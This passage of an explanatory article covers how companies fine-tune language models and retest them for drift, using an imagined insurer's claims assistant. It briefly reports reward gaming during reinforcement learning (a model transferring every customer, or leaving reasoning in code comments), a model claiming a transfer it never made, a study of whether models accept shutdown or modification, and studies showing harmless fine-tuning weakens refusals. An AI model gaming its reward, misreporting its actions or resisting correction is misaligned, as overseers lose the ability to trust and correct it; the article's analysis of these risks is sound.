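# Fine-tuning and retesting company language models so that they keep behaving as intended

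## What is a company's language model expected to do, and what counts as drift?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies use these general-purpose models for particular work, such as answering customers or searching case law, and rely on them for months or years. Over that time, a system's behaviour can move away from what its designers intended, sometimes because of training the company itself carried out, known as fine-tuning, and sometimes because of a change elsewhere. Companies ordinarily notice this by retesting the system, and to do so they must already have written down what it should do and what it did at some earlier date.

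### From a general model to a claims assistant

Developers train a language model in two rounds, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of answering or declining questions. Developers instil those habits in post-training by showing it good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, notes that some makers also train models to follow written principles of helpful and harmless behaviour, and that carefully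 worded requests can still get past this training.

The model a company starts from, its base model, has usually already learned to follow instructions and refuse some requests. (The *International AI Safety Report* uses "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has only been pretrained.) The company may then fine-tune its base model on its own examples, either changing all of the weights or only adding a few, or it may leave the weights as they are.

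An imaginary home insurer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. It must quote policy terms correctly, reply in a fixed format that the claims software can read, refuse to give legal advice, and pass disputed claims to a person. The insurer's engineers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that describes the model's job and that the software places before every customer's message. They keep the policy documents in a separate store. In a process called retrieval, the software searches that store for passages relevant to each question and gives them to the model along with the question. This means the insurer doesn't have to retrain the model whenever a policy changes, but Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that the search can fetch the wrong passage or the model can misread the right one. The assistant also has a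 tool, a function that the model can trigger, for transferring a conversation to a claims handler.

The insurer can rent the model or run it itself. If it rents, its software sends requests to the provider's computers and receives replies through an API (application programming interface), while the weights stay with the provider. If it chooses an open-weight model, it downloads the weights and runs them on machines it controls. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Over a long deployment, control may matter more than this gap in ability. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes the two options by who decides when the model changes. The provider decides for a rented model, but the company using it is still responsible for the results.

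### Expectations that someone can check

The insurer's four requirements are clear enough to discuss in a meeting, but they are too vague to test a model against. Here is one way to make them more precise, with invented thresholds.

| Expectation | Statement that a tester can check |
|---|---|
| Quote policy terms correctly | On 200 questions with known answers, every figure and exclusion matches the current policy in at least 198 replies, and no reply promises cover that the policy excludes. |
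| Answer in a fixed format | Every reply contains the claim number, policy clause, answer and next step, in that order, and the claims software reads it without error. |
| Refuse legal advice | On 60 requests such as "Would I win in court?", the assistant declines at least 59. On 60 ordinary questions in legal-sounding language, it declines no more than 2. |
| Pass disputed claims to a person | Whenever a customer contests a decision or an amount, the system log shows a transfer to a claims handler. |

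The legal-advice row needs both halves because an assistant that declined every request would pass the first half. The last row relies on the log because a model can write "I have passed this to a colleague" without triggering the transfer. Somebody still has to decide borderline cases, such as whether "£300, is that really all?" is a dispute, or whether "I can't advise you, but you'd probably win" counts as a refusal. Kaplan (2026) faced the same difficulty in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* when testing whether models accept being stopped or modified, and decided in advance to count conditional acceptance as a failure. A different rule would have produced different rates from the same answers.

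A company can't test its model against the instruction "be helpful" until it specifies what a helpful reply does. Suppose a customer asks an insurer's model whether the policy covers a burst pipe. One reviewer prefers "Yes, less your £250 excess" (the part of a loss that the customer pays), while another wants the exclusions for frost and neglect spelled out. Neither is wrong about what is helpful. The insurer could test for specific requirements, for instance that the reply answers the question in its first two sentences, names the relevant clause, and does not ask for information that the customer has already given.

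Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for companies that build on its models, treats safety the same way. It replaces the criterion "safe outputs" with a requirement that a content filter flag fewer than 0.1% of outputs in 10,000 trials. A company can check this, but the requirement does not count harm that the filter misses.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, call a set of such rules a production contract. Their example for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95% on complex database code, perfect format compliance and no security violations. They keep the categories separate so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. They acknowledge that they set the thresholds in their trial by intuition. The 198 in the table is likewise a judgment about how much error the insurer will tolerate, not the result of a calculation.

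### Drift and its four sources

Drift is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves, measured against a stated baseline. Chishti and colleagues use the term only for unintended changes that can break an application's requirements. The first, wider definition is more practical, because people have to find and examine a change before they can tell whether it is harmful.

The baseline is a record of the questions, the system's answers on a given date, and the model version, prompt, documents and settings that produced them. Gaps in this record are hard to fill later. In September 2025 Facchini tested four rented models but did not record which model the provider reported using for the answers. A year later, only one of the four was still available by the same route. For that one, the only evidence of which model had originally answered was the program that had sent the requests.

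*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, contains about the simplest measure of drift there is. Testers put the same requests to the old and the new version of a system, note the type of outcome each time (an answer, a refusal, a handover to a person), and work out how often the two versions differ:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome a version gives. If the insurer reruns 500 stored questions after an update and the outcome type changes for 15 of them, D is 3%, and a person should read those 15. D does not detect changes in content within a type. If an assistant used to quote a £250 excess and now quotes £500, D is zero for that question, which is why *RADE* pairs D with a separate check of correctness.

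A model's behaviour can change for four reasons. The most obvious is that the company retrains it. The insurer might fine-tune the assistant on old letters to customers to improve its tone, and find that it has also learned to offer opinions on liability, which the letters often contained. Kaplan warns that changing the weights can alter behaviour anywhere, including on tasks that the training never covered.

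The provider can also change a rented model. Facchini separates version drift, where the provider changes how the same model runs (for example, its safety filters or default settings), from product drift, where the provider retires or replaces the model. An insurer that runs its own open-weight model avoids both.

Changes in the parts around a model can alter its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. Zhou lists prompt templates, the retrieval system and the documents themselves, any of which can alter behaviour without any change to the host application's code. Settings can have the same effect. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and found that its answers looked normal as long as it reasoned step by step before replying. When reasoning was switched off, which operators sometimes do to save money, the same model gave visibly worse answers.

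Lastly, users begin to ask different questions. The insurer tested its assistant on thefts and burst pipes. Then a river floods, and customers ask who pays for a hotel and what happens when two policies cover the same carpet. The model hasn't changed, but it fails on these questions. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups this with silent updates by providers as "model drift", which is a little misleading because the two problems need entirely different remedies. The insurer would see no change if it reran its 500 stored questions. It would see one only by comparing against a different baseline, such as the share of last quarter's real conversations that met its expectations.

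Zhou distinguishes this shift in inputs, known as data drift, from concept drift, where the question stays the same but the right answer changes. For example, if the insurer raises its excess in January and nobody updates the document store, the assistant will keep giving the old figure, which will now be wrong.

### Old faults and random variation

A fault that has been there since launch also looks like drift to a complaints department. Suppose a handler discovers in month eight that the assistant has been wrongly telling customers that their cover includes laptops used abroad. Staff will blame the provider's latest update. But if no test at launch asked about laptops, the baseline can't show whether the fault was already there, and the only way to find out is to ask the launch version, if it still exists. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. Within a year, providers had retired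 two of them and a host had withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used.

The other is chance. Most systems choose each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) studied this by sending identical prompts to two unchanged models twenty or thirty times, and called the result "baseline behavioural drift". Random variation is a better name, since nothing has changed over time. The variation is not always small. Kaplan cites earlier work in which repeated answers from the same version of a model disagreed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Chance alone could explain the insurer's 15 changed outcomes in 500.

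Random variation between runs is easily mistaken for drift. Chishti and colleagues saw a model write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they took this as a hint that the provider had changed the model without announcing it. Chance explains the result about as well, because they ran each prompt only three to five times, and identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed within their trial.

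Facchini's study of one OpenAI model shows an old trait, a probable case of drift, and noise. The model played a venture investor who read the same startup pitch 5,400 times and decided each time how much to invest. Only the founders' names and universities varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, again in September 2026, and once more five weeks later, each time requesting the same snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model). The prompts for the two September runs were byte-for-byte identical. The effects below are in standard deviations of the amount invested.

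| Effect on the amount invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The preference for elite universities was there from the start and largely stayed, so a fund that objected to it would be objecting to an original fault rather than to drift. The figure for female founders moved about as much in five weeks as in a year, so it gives no sign of drift. The advantage for French names vanished over the year and mostly stayed away, which looks like drift. Across all nine effects that Facchini measured, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 tries, but no single effect passed the strictest test alone, so the evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any one effect. One repeat after five weeks gives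 only a rough measure of ordinary variation, and settling a case like this would take more repetitions and some statistics.

### Improvements and moving standards

Drift can be an improvement. In the same study, the model's penalties for founders from Chinese and British universities shrank by 60% and 79%, which many funds would welcome. They would still need to know about the change, because their audit describes the model's earlier behaviour. *RADE* likewise treats a nonzero D as a list of requests to inspect, not as a verdict. If the claims assistant transfers fewer conversations after an update, someone has to read the conversations to find out whether it has become better at recognising real disputes or is missing them.

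The standards of the people judging a model can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Facchini's result gives some reason to doubt that dated snapshots stay unchanged, but the rise also appeared for open-weight models, whose weights cannot change, and within the same visitor's votes over time. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner, so visitors had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without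 changing their minds about which answer was better.

Claims handlers' standards may change more slowly than those of visitors to a public website, or for other reasons. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading model outputs, found that graders revised their criteria in response to the outputs they saw, which it calls criteria drift. This suggests that no insurer will write a complete list of expectations before seeing the assistant at work, so the list needs a date and a version number, like the model. If the compliance team decides in March that "you may want to see a solicitor" counts as legal advice, recorded failures will jump that month. If the insurer has kept January's answers, it can score them again under the March rule to see whether the assistant has changed as well as the rule.

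## How do organisations adapt a base model to their own purpose?

Suppose the insurer finds that a base model meets most but not all of the expectations on its list. Its engineers can change what the model reads with each request, or train it further, which changes its weights. Editing what the model reads takes hours and is easy to undo, while training requires examples, computing time and a fresh round of tests. Companies therefore tend to start by editing what the model reads and turn to training when their test results stop improving.

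### Prompting and retrieval

The easiest way to adapt a model is to improve its prompt. Engineers write the rules into the system prompt and often add a few examples of a request and the right reply, which is called few-shot prompting. AWS's *Prompting content moderation*, a guide to Amazon's Nova models, combines a list of policies, a required reply format and one such example. Prompting needs no training data, and as HKU SPACE's *Prompting Amazon Nova 2 for content moderation* points out, a company that changes its policy only has to edit the prompt.

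Prompting works well for setting the tone, the format and which topics to decline, because developers have already trained most base models to follow such instructions. It works badly when the model lacks the knowledge or skill the instruction requires. For example, telling a model to quote a company policy correctly doesn't help if neither its training data nor its prompt includes the policy.

Retrieval can supply the missing knowledge. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report from the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters on its own language model, describes two difficulties with professional documents. Finding a long document takes little computation, but reading it takes a lot, and many run past 50,000 tokens (the words or parts of words that models process). A valid document can also be the wrong one for the question. Suppose a customer's pipe burst in December and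 the insurer rewrote its policy in January. A search for "burst pipe" may return the January wording, and an assistant that quotes it accurately will give the wrong answer.

Some knowledge is hard for a model to use even when a search finds it. C3 AI, a business software company, writes its programs in its own framework, the Type System, which does not appear in public training data. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that models that could only retrieve C3's documentation passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. When C3 let leading models work as agents, taking many steps and using tools, the pass rate rose to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. A plausible explanation is that a programmer in an unfamiliar framework needs dozens of conventions at once, and a search returns them a page at a time.

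C3 later trained its own model, Narwhal, for this work. The 11% and 60% come from C3's own tests of models it had not trained, so they show how much room there was for improvement but not how much training achieved. The insurer's case is easier because a general-purpose model can already interpret the term "excess" and needs only the amount.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, engineers collect pairs of an input and a good answer, and train the model to produce the answer when it sees the input. The training procedure tries to make the following number, called the loss, as small as possible:

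L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the example answer, and θ is the weights. The model assigns each token in the answer a probability based on the input and the tokens before it. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.05 adds 3.0. The procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the examples.

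Fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but usually computes it only on the tokens of the answer. The amount of data can be modest. AWS News' *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova* (2025) describes a model that sorts users' posts by whether they break a site's rules. Training on 10,000 examples took about an hour and produced improvements of 4.2% to 9.2% on several tests. Amazon sells the service, but gains of that size are believable on a narrow, repetitive task.

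Supervised fine-tuning is good at teaching a fixed format, a house style or a consistent way of sorting cases. It has two weaknesses, both visible in the formula. First, every token counts equally, so in a reply of 100 tokens a wrong figure for the excess is one error among a hundred, with no more weight than an error in the standard greeting. An opinion on liability in an old letter also counts as part of the right answer. Second, the loss covers only behaviour on the examples, so training can lower it while making other abilities worse.

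Because of this risk, Chen and colleagues left out a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning when they built Thomson. They had found that it changed the model's behaviour aggressively and led to rapid forgetting, even with a broad set of examples. Instead, they mixed a small amount of instruction-style data into other stages. A company with 10,000 examples and one narrow task may reasonably choose to use a separate stage, since it matters less if the model gets worse at things it will never be asked to do.

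Facts that change are poor material for this kind of training. If the insurer trains the model on last year's letters, the model learns to write £250 and may keep doing so after the figure in the retrieved policy changes to £300.

### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, which may number in the hundreds of billions. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves them fixed and trains a small addition. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. For each matrix W₀ that the engineers choose to adapt, the model uses this instead:

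W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are much smaller matrices, r is a whole number called the rank, and α scales the addition. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W₀.

| What the engineers train | Number of weights for one matrix |
|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 |
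| A LoRA adapter of rank 16 | (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 |

The adapter has 128 times fewer weights to train, about 0.8% of the total. This saves a good deal of memory, because common training procedures store several extra numbers for every weight they adjust. But it also limits the changes that training can make. With a rank of 16, every adjustment to the matrix has to be a combination of 16 patterns, which may be plenty to teach the model a reply format but too few to teach it a body of law.

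Engineers usually set B to zero at first, so that the adapted model starts out behaving exactly like the base model. They can also remove the adapter later to recover the base model and check whether the training caused a problem that someone has complained about. LoRA changes which weights are trained but not the training objective, so it works with supervised examples and with the preference and reinforcement methods described below.

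A small adapter can still have large effects. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters began with fairly simple LoRA tuning and saw the target tasks improve while other abilities got worse. Chen and colleagues later tested LoRA as a way to limit this damage while training a model on a large collection of legal and news text. It did, but the model learned correspondingly less about the law. After the remaining stages of training, it was no better in its legal knowledge or its other abilities than a model that had never been trained on the legal text. LoRA seems better suited to the insurer's problem of changing a few habits of reply than to the publisher's problem.

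### Training on preferences

Preference training can show a model what to avoid, which example answers alone can't do. It uses pairs of answers to the same question, one of which a person prefers. For instance, a customer might ask the insurer's model whether it is worth going to court. The preferred answer declines to say and mentions a solicitor, while the rejected one declines and adds "but you'd probably win". Because the two answers are otherwise nearly identical, the pair shows the model that it shouldn't predict the outcome.

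A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair, it minimises

L = −log σ(β[h(preferred) − h(rejected)])

where h(y) is the average, over the tokens of an answer y, of log(p_θ/p_ref). This compares the probability that the model now gives each token with the probability it gave before the training began. A positive h means that training has made the answer more likely. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. Both values of h are zero at the start, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 5 and the gap grows to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.31.

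Chen and colleagues used this version. Standard DPO adds up the log ratios instead of averaging them, which lets the length of an answer affect the result. Another problem is that the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues added the supervised loss on the preferred answer, with a large weight where the facts or format had to be exact and little or none where the preference was about style.

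Preference training is good at adjusting judgement and manner, such as when to decline, how blunt to be and what to mention first. Chen and colleagues applied it, after a small direct edit to the weights, to change how an open-weight model answered questions on contested political topics. Their score for this change rose by roughly 75 points out of 100, and the average of 18 ability tests moved by no more than a point, although the score under adversarial testing of the larger model they tested dropped from 95.9 to 78.8. Preference training is a poor way to teach new facts, since a pair of answers contains little information beyond the difference between them.

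The pairs can come from ordinary work. In part of the Thomson project, experts corrected the model's answers. Each corrected answer became the preferred one in a pair, and the original became the rejected one. An insurer could do the same with drafts that its claims handlers have edited.

The handlers would have to agree with each other, though, and experts often don't. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites a study in which three legal experts scored the same answers on a ten-point scale, and their scores deviated by nearly two points on average. Kardos-Nyheim argues that training on such judgements unchanged teaches a model a blend of incompatible standards. Thomson Reuters spent much of its effort measuring agreement and rewriting instructions where agreement dropped. The insurer would need to do the same with its rule about what counts as legal advice before collecting any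 pairs.

### Reinforcement learning against a grader

Sometimes a company can recognise a good result more easily than it can write one. It can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks whether code runs, or another language model with a list of criteria. The company needs tasks, a grader it trusts, and a realistic copy of the system in which the model will work, but it doesn't need example answers.

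In a common version, each attempt's score counts relative to the average for its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i and G is the number of attempts. If one attempt out of four succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the successful attempt gets +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. If all four fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning therefore suits tasks that the base model already manages now and then, particularly long ones with many steps.

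Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, adapted a base model on a large scale. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then ran reinforcement learning in close imitations of real sessions with its product. (The tool took the name Grok Build in November 2026, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

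The model's score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 when Cursor ran both models, but Kimi's maker had reported 73.0 for the base model in a different set-up. The training evidently helped most on tasks similar to those used in training, as Cursor intended.

The method's weakness is that a model can find ways to score well that nobody wanted. If the insurer had a program read the system log and give a point whenever the assistant passed a disputed claim to a person, the assistant could get full marks by transferring everyone. The program would also have to deduct points for needless transfers. During Cursor's training, the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it ignored every tool except the command line. The team watched for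 such habits and added rewards and penalties to discourage them.

Cursor has since started using its customers' reactions as the reward in training, and it releases new versions several times a day. A customer who records a baseline for the model in the morning might be using a different version by the afternoon.

### Continued pretraining

The most demanding method short of building a model from scratch is to resume pretraining on the company's own documents. The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, but it is computed on every token of ordinary text, so nobody has to write questions and answers. This is the best way to teach a model a large field that public data covers badly. However, it needs billions of tokens and tends to damage the question-answering and instruction-following behaviour that the model's maker added after the original pretraining.

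Thomson Reuters took this route after its early experiments with LoRA. It started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens selected from a pool of more than 19 trillion. Chen and colleagues describe a mixture of three roughly equal parts: the company's documents, rewritten versions of them in formats closer to the tasks the model would perform, and general material to preserve its other abilities. The company then averaged the trained weights with the earlier ones to recover abilities that had suffered, and finished with DPO and reinforcement learning.

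For comparison, they tested Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a leading commercial model from Anthropic, under the same conditions. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3.5, before training | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 91.4 | 86.1 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |
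| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

The gain in law is large. Chen and colleagues report mild forgetting only in coding, but the scores for factuality and robustness also fell. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the overall improvement relatively small and doubts that customers will automatically find it worth the price.

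The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole effort. That total included staff, experts, outside partners and earlier experiments, and Lorica reports that the effort took two years. Thomson Reuters also employed thousands of legal and tax experts and had decades of organised material. The computing cost covers neither. Chen and colleagues argue that much of the spending went on reusable research and that other institutions could follow for far less. That may be true of the training methods, but similar savings on experts seem less likely.

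Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, told Lorica that Thomson accounts for 5 to 10% of the processing in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, where it mostly reviews contracts in bulk. CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for much of the rest. Thomson is the default for the document-review feature, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson its own proprietary LLM trained on Westlaw* (2026), and customers' administrators can switch it to another model.

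Companies can also pay a provider for part of this process. Amazon's Nova Forge service gives customers copies of its Nova models from several stages of training, along with some of Amazon's own training data to mix with theirs. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk by Amazon staff, explains that developers adjust weights in large steps for most of pretraining and in ever smaller ones towards the end, so a company with a lot of new text does better to add it before the steps shrink. A company with only some question-and-answer pairs can start from the finished model.

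Reddit used the service to train a model that detects posts that break its rules. According to figures it presented at the talk, precision (the share of flagged posts that really were violations) rose by 26 percentage points, and the system missed 25% fewer threats. Reddit's technology chief, Chris Slowe, said in an Amazon announcement that the company was replacing several models with this one. Moderation suits training well because moderators make the same judgement constantly and their past decisions can be used as examples.

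### What the claims assistant needs

The insurer's problems are smaller than Thomson Reuters', and most of them have a cheap remedy worth trying before any training.

| What goes wrong | What to try first | When training makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes the wrong excess | Repair the search, and label each policy document with the dates it applied | Hardly ever, because the figures will change again |
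| Replies break the fixed format | Put two examples in the prompt, and let the software fill in the claim number | If failures persist, a LoRA adapter trained on a few thousand correct replies |
| It slips into legal advice | Add borderline cases to the prompt | If handlers keep correcting the same fault, preference pairs made from their corrections |
| It misses disputed claims | Define a dispute in the prompt, with examples | If definitions don't help, supervised fine-tuning on past conversations that handlers have labelled |

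Continued pretraining would be excessive for the amount of text the insurer has. If it had 2,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each, that would be 10 million tokens, or one for every 20,000 in Thomson's mixture. Reinforcement learning might eventually improve transfers, but the insurer would need a convincing simulation of upset customers, and building one would be a substantial project.

One reason sometimes given for fine-tuning is that it shortens the prompt, because a trained model no longer needs the instructions. This often saves little money. A 3,000-token prompt sent with 100,000 messages a month adds up to 300 million tokens. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives an input price of $0.50 per million tokens for the successor to Composer 2, and at that price the prompt costs $150 a month. An insurer with a thousand times as many messages would have a stronger case for fine-tuning,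 since the same prompt would cost it $150,000 a month.

The insurer is likely to do best by using retrieval for the policy terms, a prompt for the rules, and at most a small adapter for any remaining faults. It would then have three things to record in its baseline, each of which could change separately.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

An insurer that does decide to train a rented model has fewer places to go than it had a year ago. OpenAI used to let customers upload examples and fine-tune some of its models without any special arrangement. It is now closing this self-serve platform in three steps, which OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products it is withdrawing, set out as follows in August 2026:

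- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform have been unable to start.
- On 2 July 2026, OpenAI stopped new training for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new models.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models underneath them.

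OpenAI explained the decision in an email that Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, similarly told followers that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and is too risky compared with good prompts, tools and quality checks. A developer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, suspected that OpenAI simply wanted to save money. Both explanations could be true, since a company that wants to save money has reason to cut a service that fewer customers need.

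The explanation is convincing for formats and tone, which the insurer would mostly have used fine-tuning for, but less convincing for specialised knowledge. In announcing its Thomson model, Thomson Reuters (2026) says that training produces gains that access to the right documents does not. One piece of its evidence is weak. Kardos-Nyheim reports that 83% of Thomson's claims in research reports were supported by the sources it cited, against 65% and 68% for two leading models. But Thomson searched the company's legal databases while the other models searched the open web, so the databases may explain the difference.

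The comparison with Qwen is better evidence, because both models had the same tools and the trained one scored 15 points higher on the legal agent test. But Claude Opus 4.8, without Thomson Reuters' training, scored a point higher than the trained model. For a company that can choose any model, these results support OpenAI's view nearly as well as Thomson Reuters'.

The stronger case against OpenAI concerns cost and control. PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026) reports a claim that general-purpose models can cost five to ten times as much to run as specialised ones. The claim comes from Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building specialised models, but it is plausible that specialised models cost less for simple, repetitive work, where a small trained model can replace a large one. Control matters to companies that don't want a provider to decide when their model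 changes. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools, wrote that a few companies like Cursor were training more than ever, while everyone else had moved their efforts into the prompts, tools and tests around the model.

Other providers have kept their services open. In February 2026, before OpenAI's notice, Microsoft promised in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that existing customers could keep training those two OpenAI models on its platform until at least the end of September. For the newer GPT-4.1 models, Microsoft said training would continue until the base models retired, and customers could use their fine-tuned models for a year after that. Amazon offers training for its Nova models, and Sawers noted in May that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon. Anyone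 with suitable computers can train an open-weight model, and no provider can withdraw that option for a copy already downloaded.

Wherever a company trains, the resulting weights are tied to one base model. A LoRA adapter consists of corrections to particular matrices in that model, so adding it to a different model would make no sense even if the sizes matched. The company can reuse its examples, preference pairs and graders to train a new base model. Lorica reports that C3 AI has repeated its training across five generations of models as better open-weight ones appeared, and Kardos-Nyheim writes that Thomson has changed its base model many times.

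## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned, and why?

Suppose the insurer trains a LoRA adapter on a few thousand good replies, and the assistant now keeps to its fixed format. Because the adapter affects every reply, the training may also have changed when the assistant refuses, how well it reads a policy, or how it handles questions unrelated to claims. Researchers have paid more attention to the loss of refusals than to the other unintended changes.

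### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of everyday questions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly, which later studies have reused. They then sent the models 330 requests of kinds that the makers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 was the judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) and rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Harmfulness rose in both models, though by less than when the training examples were deliberately harmful. Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may have erased some of the effects of the models' safety training, or that training the models to be more helpful may have worked against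 it.

Those models are now obsolete, but later ones have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca. They measured the share of harmful requests each model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. All figures are percentages.

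| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

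Fine-tuning on a hundred examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama answered from one in sixteen to three in four. The training adjusted the weights only 25 times, going through the examples five times in batches of 20. But the adjustments were large, because Guo and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls their size, 2.5 times higher than in their own safety training. A lower rate might do less damage. In Llama, at least, the adapter did no harm with 100 examples but a good deal with 5,000, and an insurer with a few thousand replies is closer to the second case.

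The training data most like an insurer's comes from *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, which describes models of up to 8 billion weights trained on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages. The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Averaged over the models, strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits after training. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information, which a company has other reasons to remove. Support staff presumably refuse very little in writing, so the training data contains thousands of requests followed by help and hardly any refusals.

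SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories of requests, including some that an insurer's customers are unlikely to make, such as how to build a bomb. It also includes requests for unqualified medical, financial and legal advice, and the insurer wants its assistant to decline requests for legal advice. An average score across all the categories doesn't show whether the assistant still does this after fine-tuning, but the insurer can check with its own list of 60 requests for legal advice.

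The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the language of the test. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and used the English and translated sets to train adapters for six small models. They tested 357 models, including repeats and variations. Google's Gemma-3-4B hardly changed on the English test after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In two-thirds of the comparisons, harmful answers rose more when a model was trained and tested in the same non-English language than when it was trained and tested in English. An insurer that trained a model on Portuguese letters and tested it only in English could miss most of the change.

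### Models that get safer, and tests that disagree

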